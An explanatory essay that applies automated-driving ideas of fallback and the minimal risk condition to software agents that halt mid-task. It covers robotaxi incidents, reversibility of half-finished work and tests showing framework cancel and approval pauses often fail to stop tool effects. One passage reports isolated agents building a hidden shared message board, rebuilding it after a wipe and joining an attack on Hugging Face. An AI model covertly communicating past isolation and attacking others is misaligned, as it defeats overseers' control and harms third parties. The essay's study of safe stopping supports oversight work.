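# Safe stopping states for software agents, modelled on the minimal risk condition in automated driving

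## What is a minimal risk condition, and what does fallback mean?

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped condition to which a person or an automated system brings a vehicle when a trip cannot continue. A typical example is a car standing on the road shoulder with its hazard lights flashing. Fallback is the response to the failure, in which a person takes the wheel or the system itself brings the car to a stop. Companies now give multi-step office work to software agents, which are programs built around a language model, and these can also fail partway through a task. An agent may leave a refund half made, a login session open and a message waiting to go out. A safe stopping state for an agent would be one in which it can take no further action and the expected harm stays acceptable until someone takes over. It is not obvious that software has such a state. The driving standards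 are a good place to start because they define what counts as a stop and who is responsible for reaching it.

### The driving terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the field as J3016. SAE, an association of engineers, wrote the 2021 text jointly with ISO, the international standards body. The document defines terms but imposes no requirements. The next revision began in August 2023, according to a project page from DIN, the German standards institute (*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*).

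J3016 defines its key terms around the *dynamic driving task*, which is what a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic, such as steering, braking, signalling, watching the road and reacting to what appears on it. The task doesn't include choosing the destination. An *automated driving system* (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform this whole task on a sustained basis. SAE uses the term only for levels 3 to 5 of a scale that runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5, where the system can drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could.

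Below level 5, a system works only within its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as road type, weather, time of day and speed. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that may run only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The edge of the domain can also be gradual. In another example, a motorway system needs clearly visible lane lines. It can cross a short stretch of worn paint using a digital map or the car ahead, but if the lines stay hidden for longer, it prompts a person to take over.

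*Fallback* is the response when the car leaves that domain, or when a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. Under the 2021 definition, a person performing the fallback may either keep driving or bring the car to a minimal risk condition, whereas an ADS has only the second option. FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), a European glossary entry that follows a 2022 ISO specification, makes the same distinction. A human takeover therefore need not involve stopping. For example, when a traffic-jam system meets a crash scene it cannot handle, the person can steer around the wreck and keep going.

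SAE International also treats driving and fallback as distinct functions, and being able to perform one does not imply being able to perform the other. This is probably the idea in the document that transfers best to software agents, because an agent's skill at a task is not evidence that it can abandon the task well.

At level 3, the person who must respond is the *fallback-ready user*, who is qualified and able to operate the vehicle and is receptive to the system's requests and to evident failures that trigger no request. SAE compares being receptive to noticing a fire alarm, which a person can do without monitoring the alarm. It expects the user to notice a tyre bursting and the car pulling to one side, but not that the glass has dropped out of a side mirror. The system can continue driving for at least several seconds after issuing a request. A user who has improperly fallen asleep is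 still the fallback-ready user, because the role comes from the system's design.

The definition of the *minimal risk condition* has changed. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) defined it as "a condition" to which a user or an ADS may bring a vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not be "completed". The 2021 edition replaced "a condition" with "a stable, stopped condition" and "completed" with "continued". The older wording did not by itself rule out a car crawling along with its lights flashing, but the newer wording does. The change of verb also allows for a trip that cannot continue now but may still be completed later, as when a level 5 car meets a white-out snowstorm, pulls over and waits for the weather to clear.

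*Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, shows how BSI's definition changed in a similar sequence. In January 2020, BSI described a state in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. By June of that year, it described a stable, stopped condition. In 2022, BSI widened the purpose from avoiding a crash to avoiding "a collision or other loss", and in 2023 it introduced the term *minimal risk manoeuvre* for the driving that gets the vehicle to that condition. "Other loss" is the easiest wording to apply to software, because software doesn't physically collide with anything.

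The last term covers the case in which nobody performs the fallback. A *failure mitigation strategy* is a function of the vehicle, separate from the ADS, that brings the car to a controlled stop in its path. It acts when a level 3 user has ignored a request for a prolonged period, or when a catastrophic event, such as the loss of both main and backup power, has disabled the ADS. SAE International does not count the result as a minimal risk condition, even though a bystander could not distinguish it from a stop that an ADS made in its lane.

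### Who has to guarantee the stop

SAE International's *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'*, an article on the 2021 revision, describes a clearer distinction between levels 3 and 4 as the main change. At both levels the system drives without supervision inside its domain, but the levels differ in what happens when the driving has to end.

A level 3 system may be able to stop the car safely by itself in some circumstances, such as when the road has a clear shoulder. It cannot guarantee a safe stop everywhere in its domain, so a person has to be available to take over. A level 4 system must guarantee a safe stop itself, and its user is a passenger who may be asleep. As the motorway ends, a level 4 car may alert the passenger to resume driving, but if nobody responds, it performs the fallback and reaches a minimal risk condition.

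SAE International classifies a system that manages the stop in most, but not all, foreseeable conditions as level 3, and rejects the label "partial" level 4. No set of tests could fully verify a system's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the feature to do, including who is meant to deal with a failure.

### Smith's objection

Standards define the minimal risk condition loosely, so a promise to reach one is loose too. According to SAE International, the condition at levels 4 and 5 varies with the type and extent of the failure, the operational design domain and the circumstances of the moment. The vehicle may stop in its current lane or drive back to the depot. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance for United Nations rules on automated driving, which is similarly flexible. Under the proposal, the rules set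 out when a car needs a minimal risk condition but not how to reach it or which end state to choose, though the guidance expects a full stop with the parking brake on.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor whose work J3016 cites, argues in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that this looseness breaks the level scale by making the definition of level 4 "tautological". If a minimal risk condition is whatever stopped state a given system can manage within its faults and limits, then every system that reliably stops has reached one, however badly it is placed. Level 4 is defined by reliably reaching a minimal risk condition, so a system that can only halt in its lane would be level 4, and no system would be level 3. Yet the textbook level 3 system has long been one that stops the car when the person fails to respond, without consistently moving it to the shoulder.

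SAE has a partial answer. It remarks that a level 3 system might manage the stop only where there is a free shoulder, which makes sense only if some stops do not qualify as a minimal risk condition. But the text does not specify which ones, and it accepts a stop in the travel lane at level 4. Smith is right that a reader cannot work out the standard from the definition.

His remedy is to split the concept in two. The *attainable* minimal risk condition is the state that the car can reach given constraints in the ADS, in the rest of the vehicle and in the surroundings. The *expected* minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given constraints in the rest of the vehicle and in the surroundings, with no allowance for defects in the ADS. Smith works through three cases, each with a level 4 system:

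- **A broken driveshaft.** The shaft that carries power to the wheels snaps in heavy traffic, and the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder. Stopping in the lane, turning on the flashers and calling for help is the best that any system could do. Attainable and expected conditions coincide.
- **A blizzard.** Snow suddenly makes a narrow road impassable for every vehicle, whoever or whatever is driving. Again a stop in the lane can be both the attainable and the expected condition.
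- **A deer strike.** The car hits a deer and loses critical sensors. The wheels turn and the shoulder is there, but the system can no longer detect whether the way to it is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can now do, so that is the attainable condition. The expected condition is still the shoulder, and the system has failed to reach it.

Failure in this sense need not mean blame. Engineers plan for occasional faults, and a halted car may be the least bad result of one. Smith argues that an acceptable failure is still a failure, and that the definition should not hide this. A human driver who has a heart attack may also stop in the lane, but a manufacturer can fit a car with spare sensors and a second power supply, and nobody can redesign a human that way. If the manufacturer leaves out the second power supply, the expected condition does not change, and the car fails to meet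 it.

The split lets him set a minimum requirement that when a trip cannot continue, the car should end up outside the active lanes unless the surroundings, or the vehicle apart from its ADS, prevent it. This applies at every level, with the person expected to meet it at level 3 and the system at level 4. It also casts doubt on examples that the standards bodies treat as unproblematic. BSI's example of a minimal risk condition is a slow urban shuttle that halts at once because its forward lidar (a laser distance sensor) is damaged. That looks a lot like the deer strike. If a shuttle with a working sensor could have pulled out of traffic, the halt is only the attainable condition.

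Smith concedes that his expected condition has one big disadvantage. It excuses faults in the vehicle but not in the ADS, so someone has to say where the ADS ends. For example, the brake actuator, which turns an electronic command into braking force, could count as part of the ADS or part of the vehicle, and the answer may depend on whether an ordinary car would have the same part. In a vehicle designed for automation from the start, with every system closely integrated, there may be no good place to divide them. SAE separates the two in its scope statement but acknowledges that in practice they may share processors and code.

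Smith replies that SAE already needs this distinction between the vehicle and the ADS, because it defines a failure mitigation strategy as a function of the vehicle and not of the ADS. That is fair, but it shows only that his scheme is no worse than SAE's on this point. The distinction would matter more under his scheme, because the failure of any part that a manufacturer can assign to "the vehicle" would lower what the public may expect.

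### From cars to software agents

An *agent* consists of a model and a harness. The *model* is a trained language model, which takes in text and produces text but cannot by itself move money or delete a file. The *harness* is the program around the model. It assembles the model's input (its instructions, the history of the task and the results so far), sends it to the model and receives the reply. The reply may contain a *tool call*, a request for an action in another program or service, such as refunding a charge. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the harness ends the run. A *platform* is an outside service that hosts the agent or on which the agent acts, such as a cloud provider or a payment company.

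In this analogy, the agent corresponds roughly to the ADS, and the platforms are something like the rest of the vehicle and the road. Fallback and the failure mitigation strategy both have fairly direct counterparts. In fallback, an employee takes over the refund and finishes it, or the agent itself brings the task to a stop. The failure mitigation strategy corresponds to a payment company cutting off a malfunctioning agent's access, which stops the agent regardless of what it has left half done.

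Smith's distinction also applies to software agents. The equivalent of the blizzard is the payment company's service going down between two steps of a refund, because no agent, however well built, could finish or reverse the refund through that service just then. The equivalent of the deer strike is the harness crashing and losing its record of which tool calls it has already made. The payment service still works, but the agent can no longer tell what is safe to do next. Halting may be the best it can now manage, but it is not what its owner was entitled to expect. The brake actuator also has an equivalent, which is worse because different companies may supply the model, the harness and the cloud on which both run, so a dispute over which part failed is also a dispute between firms.

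The road shoulder has no obvious counterpart for software agents. It exists before anything goes wrong, the carmaker does not have to build it, and a car can usually stand there for a while at low risk, although even on the road stopping has sometimes done harm. Ending an agent's run is easy, but it is like stopping in the lane, because a payment may have gone out while the customer's account still shows the debt. What state of a half-finished task would correspond to the shoulder? And is the agent itself, the person who set it to work, or the platform it acts on responsible for getting it there?

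## Does stopping make a car safe?

A stationary car is usually less likely to crash than a moving one, but J3016 does not require the remaining risk to be acceptable. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a *safe state*, which poses no unreasonable risk, from a minimal risk condition, which is whatever state the safety mechanism brings the car to and may still be too dangerous to count as safe. Robotaxi incidents in San Francisco have shown that both the manoeuvre and the stop can do harm.

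### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped on top of her, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical part by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence from both in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Times here are measured from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

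- **2.9 seconds before:** A human driver in the next lane hits the woman at 21.7 mph on a pedestrian crossing.
- **0.78 seconds before:** She enters the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. Braking at this instant would have avoided contact altogether, but the robotaxi speeds up slightly.
- **Impact:** The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. Its collision detection system registers a side impact. A quarter of a second later the left front wheel runs over her.
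- **1.78 seconds after:** The robotaxi comes to a halt.
- **1.83 seconds after:** It accelerates again to reach a minimal risk condition at the kerb, and drags her at up to 7.7 mph.
- **5.8 seconds after:** Her body has made a wheel slip, and the software responds to the slip by slowing the car. It comes to rest three seconds later.

The car pulled over because its software made two mistakes. It mistook a frontal collision for a side collision, when a frontal collision should have triggered an emergency stop with no further movement. It also misjudged the car's position. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so moving offered little benefit.

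Exponent found no fault in the sensors. The left-side camera showed the woman's lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. A self-check for broken components would have passed. The final stop was partly luck, because the software was reacting to a slipping wheel and not to a trapped person. Without that reaction, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

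Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. Koopman recommends that after a collision a car stay still until the position of every vulnerable person nearby is known, including anyone underneath it, and he argues that a short wait for remote help justifies blocking the lane. He suggests the designers may have chosen otherwise because Cruise had drawn heavy criticism for cars that stopped in traffic. That is conjecture, but any rule that requires cars to clear the road can conflict with protecting the people around them. A car with a false picture of its surroundings can do more harm by heading for its expected minimal risk condition than by settling for the attainable one.

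Cruise paid for both reports that Koopman drew on, and parts of the Exponent text are blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company favourably. The facts above are mostly unfavourable to Cruise, which makes them easier to believe.

### Choosing where to stop

The standards have since become more specific about the manoeuvre. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of ISO 23793, sorts minimal risk manoeuvres into types. In a *straight stop* (type 1), the car brakes along its current path. In an *in-lane stop* (type 2), it also steers to stay in its lane. A *road-shoulder stop* takes it out of traffic. According to *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026), a draft second part of the standard sets the requirements and tests for road-shoulder stops.

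The automated driving system picks the type of manoeuvre that best reduces risk given the vehicle's state and the surrounding traffic, and it may switch types partway through. ISO gives principles for this choice but no algorithm. The aim is the safest achievable stop rather than the fastest. The manoeuvre may break traffic rules, for example by ending in a live lane. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the system cannot return to normal driving by itself.

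A simple stop may be unsafe even when the car carries it out correctly. Several members of Brettin's team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the follower reacted, and concluded that under their assumptions this fallback could be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues argue that a stop made without analysing the surroundings should not be called a minimal risk manoeuvre, though it may happen to end in a minimal risk condition.

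ISO leaves out how a system detects its own failure and decides to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible triggers. This is a large omission because a car can carry out each type of stop perfectly and still choose the wrong one, as the Cruise car did when it responded to a frontal impact by pulling over.

### When the stopped car is the problem

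Stopping also moves risk from the car to the people around it. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects eleven entries on automated vehicles from news reports, public hearings and court records. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2026, a robotaxi stopped in the road near a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew until responders steered it away by hand.

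Tandon and colleagues conclude that the minimal risk condition assumes that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle. The cases support that conclusion, but they cannot show how often stopping causes trouble, because nobody counted the stops that caused none. Some cases don't involve a harmful stop. In one, a car drove away from police officers, and in another, a food-delivery robot was in the path of a fire engine.

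On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks early on, when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests arrived together and formed a backlog, and cars waited at junctions for answers.

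The cars could cross intersections with dark traffic signals, and Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 that day. The problem was a queue for remote assistance, which no single car could detect. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistance staff across Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The whole fleet had more than 2,500 vehicles across several cities, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Even if all the staff worked at once, that is about 36 cars per person.

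Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages, each lasting at least two minutes according to Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this seems to confuse stoppages with cars. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., so some must have stalled more than once.

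The harm to emergency services is clearer. SFCTA's summary of the hearing lists at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, an ambulance delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters blocked on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests, so the failure that stranded the cars also delayed reports about them. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive about a car in the way of a fire engine. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m. It has declined to say how long its disabled cars obstructed traffic, so the total harm from the stops is unknown.

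These cars may not even have reached a minimal risk condition. ISO treats a temporary stop within the operational design domain as part of normal driving, and a car waiting for a reply may never have started a fallback. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith extends his objection to stops in live lanes to these pauses, and says a system arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses where a human driver would not. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Freeing them may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if the operator handles each car separately.

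Waymo plans to tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark signals don't need to ask remote workers what to do. This removes the queue of requests, but it also removes a human check and depends on Waymo recognising the outage correctly. It doesn't obviously help when something else stops many cars at once. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. But Smith worries that if the power cut had also taken down the wireless network, no number of remote workers could have reached the cars.

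A stopped car can also run out of the power it needs to leave. In July 2026, robotaxis idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). They needed recovery crews because they could no longer drive off when the road cleared.

### Leaving the stopped state

Most work on the minimal risk manoeuvre covers only the period until the car stops. Kröger and Brettin ask how a private car then gets back into traffic or off the road. The answer depends on why the car stopped, and they list 27 reasons in three groups. The largest group covers failures and disturbances inside the operational design domain, such as a hardware fault, a lost radio link, flash ice or a traffic jam. A smaller group covers cases where the car reaches the limits of that domain. The last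 covers what the designers did not expect or allow for, including misbehaving passengers.

The cause of a stop matters because European Union rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after a check that the cause has gone. The system's self-checks, a person on board or a remote operator may confirm this. ISO 23793 always requires human interaction before the car resumes. The Cruise crash is a reason to prefer the ISO rule to self-checks, since that car's components were all in order.

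Still, putting a person in charge solves little of the problem. The remote operator has to understand the scene inside and outside the car, make sure the cause of the stop is gone, plan a way back into traffic, and perhaps switch off the automated system and take control. Afterwards the operator watches how the car performs and hands control back. The operator may have to do all this after hours of inactivity, and several cars may need help at once. The operator also relies mainly on the stranded car's own sensors and data link, which may be what failed. Kröger and Brettin consider operator errors likely, although they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

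The operator can then leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it limp to a better place. If the car is in a motorway lane, the operator is under strong pressure to move it. But the connection may drop partway, a damaged car may swerve into a faster lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to set off. On a motorway shoulder, merging with fast traffic may be more dangerous than staying put, even for a car in working order. On an urban shoulder, the operator usually has time to send for someone. In some cases, according to the paper, both staying and moving carry an unacceptable risk.

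The rules give little guidance on these problems. EU law leaves the procedure after a stop to the manufacturer's operating manual. German law lets the remote operator approve or choose among manoeuvres that the system proposes. In Switzerland, only a driver on the spot may move a car that cannot move itself. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for cases where nobody can remove the cause of the stop, or for partial failures, such as a car that still drives but has lost its backup power supply. Among other things, they propose restricting where a car may drive, so that it never enters a road where an emergency stop would leave it in unacceptable danger.

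The paper gives little evidence of how often an operator faces a hard choice. Its decision trees can show that an operator may face one, but they cover only five of the reasons, came from two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants, and have no probabilities attached to their branches. The gap in the rules doesn't depend on those trees, however, and fleets probably widen it because, according to the paper, a road shoulder may not have room for many stopped vehicles.

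### Tests for a software agent

Software engineers can reproduce each of these failures in tests of software agents. To imitate the Cruise error, a tester could interrupt an agent just after it has sent a refund request and before the payment company replies. The agent should find out whether the money moved before it does anything else. If it sends the refund again or tells the customer that the refund failed, it is acting on an unchecked assumption, as the Cruise car did when it pulled over with someone underneath.

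The tester measures the harm from waiting by leaving the halted agent alone for an hour, then for a day, and recording what has got worse, such as an expired login or a second bill sent to the customer. A trial with a single agent would not reproduce what happened in December 2025, so a further test should disable a service that hundreds of agents share and measure how long their requests for human approval wait. Finally, the tester repairs the fault and asks a member of staff to decide whether the agent may restart, using evidence besides the agent's own account of its condition.

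## What does a software agent leave unfinished when it stops?

A broken-down car is in one place and can be towed away, but a software agent that stops has often changed several systems belonging to different companies, and those systems keep running. The agent can leave behind half-corrected records, unanswered requests and access rights that still work. Some of these cause harm within minutes, and others only when the month's accounts close.

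### The refund example

In a hypothetical case, a company's invoice charged a customer twice for the same $480 service, and the customer paid both charges. An agent sets out to correct this. It cancels the old invoice in the accounting system and asks the payment provider to refund $480, but it receives no answer before it stops. It has not yet issued the new invoice. It still holds a lock that keeps anyone else from editing the customer's record, and an administrator token, a digital pass valid for eight hours. It has also scheduled an email for later that day, promising the customer a fix by Friday.

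### How quickly each leftover does harm

The cancelled invoice is part of a *partial write*, a set of changes the agent made in some places but not others. A database can usually guarantee that a group of changes takes effect either completely or not at all, but that guarantee rarely extends to another company's system. The accounts now show a customer's payment without a valid invoice. This does no harm until a person or program acts on the records, for example when a nightly job books the payment as credit.

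Once another agent has started acting on an error, dealing with the original error is not enough. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong entry in a device schedule that one agent supplied to a second, a household assistant that controlled a lamp. Withholding the faulty schedule before the assistant had read it prevented every wrong lamp command. When the alert came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work, withholding the schedule let through 13 wrong commands per run, as many as doing nothing.

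The refund request is a different problem because its outcome is unknown. *Advanced error handling*, a guide for programmers from the payment company Stripe, warns that a connection may close before the reply arrives, and that reconnecting does not show whether the request succeeded. Waiting an hour does little harm, but if the agent guesses that the request failed and sends it again, it may immediately pay the customer twice.

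Waiting too long can also make a retry unsafe. Stripe lets programmers attach an *idempotency key*, an identifier that makes the receiver carry out a request only once, however often it arrives. A retry with the same key and details is safe for 24 hours. After that, Stripe may have deleted the key and could treat the retry as a new refund, so it tells programmers to stop retrying and look up what happened. If the harness kept the key only in memory and then crashed, it can't retry safely even within the 24 hours.

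A lock causes trouble once a colleague needs the record, perhaps because the customer has phoned. Many systems release locks after a set time, but in others a lock stays until someone clears it. Automatic release can let another program edit a half-corrected record. Similarly, stock or hotel rooms that an agent has reserved are unavailable to other customers until the reservation lapses.

The administrator token does nothing by itself, but anyone who obtains it during the next eight hours can do whatever the agent could do. It therefore has the widest range of possible harm, and that harm could occur at any time in those eight hours. Revoking the token early would reduce this risk, but the repair may need the same permissions. There seems to be little research on this conflict. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in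 only 27 of the 435 works it coded, and no work that scored the rollback of tool effects after the agent's authority had lapsed.

An agent may also have started other programs, given part of the task to sub-agents or set up scheduled jobs. These can keep running after the agent stops, following instructions that no longer make sense. Some of this work runs on other companies' computers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Under its *Tasks* extension, a server can respond to a tool call with a handle, which the agent uses to collect the result later. If the agent stops, it may lose the handle while the job continues.

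Even halting every running agent may not be enough. Zhan and colleagues report that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used a shared software repository as a message board. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, agents from new runs had built another board, and about 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new agents evidently still had some way to communicate.

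The scheduled email will go out on time whether or not the agent is running, but it is easy to hold back until then. The email's promise is doubtful even if the refund went through. Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses* explains that "Refunded" means only that the company has initiated the refund, and that the money takes 5 to 10 business days to arrive. With a provider that works this way, the customer could still be waiting for the money on Friday.

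Cloud resources are the slowest to do harm. If an agent rents a server for a calculation and stops before shutting it down, the bill grows by the hour until someone notices. The bill may be trivial for one small machine but serious for a cluster of AI processors. A forgotten server may also hold customer data.

### Which effects can be reversed

In planning, the branch of AI that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions returns the world to the state it was in before. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*, by Med, Chrpa and colleagues, extends this definition to actions with more than one possible outcome. An action taken in a given state is *weakly reversible* if every possible outcome has at least one path back to that state, even if bad luck along the way could block it. It is *strongly reversible*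 if there is a recovery plan that can end only in that state and always keeps it reachable. The strong form assumes fairness, meaning that an action repeated forever eventually produces each of its possible outcomes.

An action may meet either definition and still be too expensive to reverse. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) therefore adds a budget. An action is strongly reversible within a budget *k* if recovery costs at most *k* in the worst case. In the paper's example, a shopping agent orders an item that is in its cart. Every action costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Before the order ships, getting back to the earlier state costs 3 (cancel the order, find the item again, put it back in the cart). After it ships, getting back costs 12, because the agent has to return the item instead of cancelling the order.

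Even the figure of 12 assumes that things go well. The item may become unavailable just before the agent puts it back in the cart, and then the agent has to search again. Under fairness the agent eventually succeeds, but no budget covers the worst case. Fairness is also a poor assumption for a real outage or a discontinued product, where repeating the request may never help.

Payments change class in the same way as the order. Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments* says that cancelling a payment before it completes is free, while refunding it afterwards may incur a fee, and the original processing fee is not returned. According to Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments*, staff can cancel a bank-transfer refund that is still waiting for action. Once the $480 has reached the customer, the company can recover a mistaken refund only by charging the customer again or asking for the money back.

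Reversibility also depends on who has seen the effect and who is trying to undo it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. The agent, or whoever it acts for, must already have permission to write that state back without another person's help. And nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the change. A backup of the customer's record is therefore not enough if the administrator token has expired, or if the customer has already received an email about the change.

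Restoring files can also harm people inside the company. Waghmare and Sufi restored files from snapshots after a simulated colleague had made further edits, which returned the files to their earlier state and erased the colleague's work.

For a stopped agent, four classes of effect are useful:

- *Reversible* effects can go back to the earlier state at negligible cost.
- Effects that are *reversible at a cost* leave something behind, such as a fee or a correction in the accounts. The usual remedy is *compensation*, a new action that offsets the old one.
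- *Deferrable* effects have not happened yet, and someone can still hold them back.
- *Irreversible* effects have no acceptable remedy.

*Revisable by Design* (2026), which presents a theory of agents whose instructions change during a task, uses the same classes except the deferrable one. It treats a task's reversibility as a property of the agent's tools, known before the run begins. The shopping example gives good reason to doubt this, because undoing the order costs four times as much once it ships, even though the agent's tools are the same.

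The classes also depend on what counts as part of a change's effect. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a system that blocks hard-to-reverse tool calls in advance, gives anything labelled an external side effect a reversibility score of zero. Waghmare and Sufi are more lenient about changes that merely trigger a notification, and class them by whether the change itself is recoverable. Only 75 of their 148 draft classifications matched the ratings of a human reviewer, who was Sufi himself. In 67 cases he rated the change as harder to undo than the draft did, partly because of different assumptions about who would see it. He mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested, so the comparison shows how ambiguous the classes are but not which rating was right.

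POLAR scores a whole sequence of actions by its least reversible step. That rule is sensible for deciding whether an agent should begin, but it is less useful after a stop, because an email that can't be recalled doesn't make a lock harder to release. Each leftover therefore needs its own entry, as in the table below. The times are estimates for the invented case.

| Leftover in the refund example | Effect class | Time until harm if nobody acts |
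|---|---|---|
| Customer record locked | Reversible by releasing the lock | Minutes, or whenever a colleague next needs the record |
| Administrator token still valid | Reversible by revoking it, though actions taken with it may not be | Any moment in the next eight hours |
| Email scheduled | Deferrable until it goes out, then irreversible | Later the same day, and again on Friday if the promise fails |
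| Refund requested, outcome unknown | If it happened, reversible at a cost at best | At once if someone guesses wrongly; at Stripe, the safe retry ends after 24 hours |
| Old invoice cancelled | Reversible until others act on the change, then at a cost | Hours to weeks, depending on who next uses the accounts |
| New invoice not issued | Deferrable | Days to weeks, when the customer asks for it or the accounts close |

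### What a stop command stops

"Stop the agent" can mean stopping the model, the harness or the effects. If an operator stops the model, it produces no new tool calls, but the harness may still be carrying out earlier ones. Stopping the harness ends the loop, so no further requests should go out, but a program it started or a service it called may carry on. Stopping the effects requires a control outside the loop, such as a payment provider that rejects the agent's token or a mail system that holds its email. In the refund example, stopping the model and the harness would leave every row of the table unchanged.

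Developers usually build harnesses with an *agent framework*, a library that supplies the loop and commands for pausing or cancelling it. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether those commands prevent tools from taking effect in six frameworks: LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. Most of the tests used no language model. Khan wrote tiny workflows whose tools recorded when their effects became final, cancelled each workflow partway through, and checked whether the effect still occurred after the calling program had registered the cancellation.

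In all six frameworks, a tool could still take effect after cancellation, depending on how it ran. In the five Python frameworks, a tool running on a separate thread (a parallel line of execution within the program) finished its work after the cancellation. Tools written in Python's asynchronous style, which pause at points where the program can interrupt them, stopped cleanly in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. Equivalent asynchronous code in the JavaScript version of LangGraph did not stop. An operator pressing a cancel button would normally not know which kind of tool was running.

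Timeouts were less consistent. In three of the frameworks, the work took effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished and taken effect. The OpenAI framework did not allow its timeout to be set on a type of tool that it could not interrupt, so the developer at least learns of the problem in advance.

Pausing for human approval had a more serious gap. Five of the frameworks can ask for approval before an action, but all five could run another action in the same step while the person was deciding. Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks likely to trigger the problem. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action took effect during the approval pause. The rate varied from 133 of 300 for GPT-4o to none for a DeepSeek model, because the models differed in how often they requested several actions at once. Whenever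 a model requested an action that needed approval alongside another that had an effect, the effect occurred during the pause.

These figures don't show how often stopping fails in practice. Khan chose the tasks for the live test, and on a customer-service benchmark by other researchers, the models mostly made their changes one at a time. The cancellation results generalise more easily because they come from the frameworks and would be the same with a better model. Khan also found that users had publicly reported a LangGraph component that did not stop when cancelled and a LlamaIndex workflow that ran to completion after a cancellation or timeout.

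The frameworks' own documentation is mostly consistent with these results. Zhan and colleagues surveyed seven frameworks and protocols and found that stopping work already under way is mostly cooperative, meaning that the tool or service has to respond to the request. Only killing a process forces a stop, and that cannot recall a request that has already reached another company. In Khan's test of Temporal, a system for running long workflows reliably, a tool that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped, while an otherwise identical tool that never reported back completed its action.

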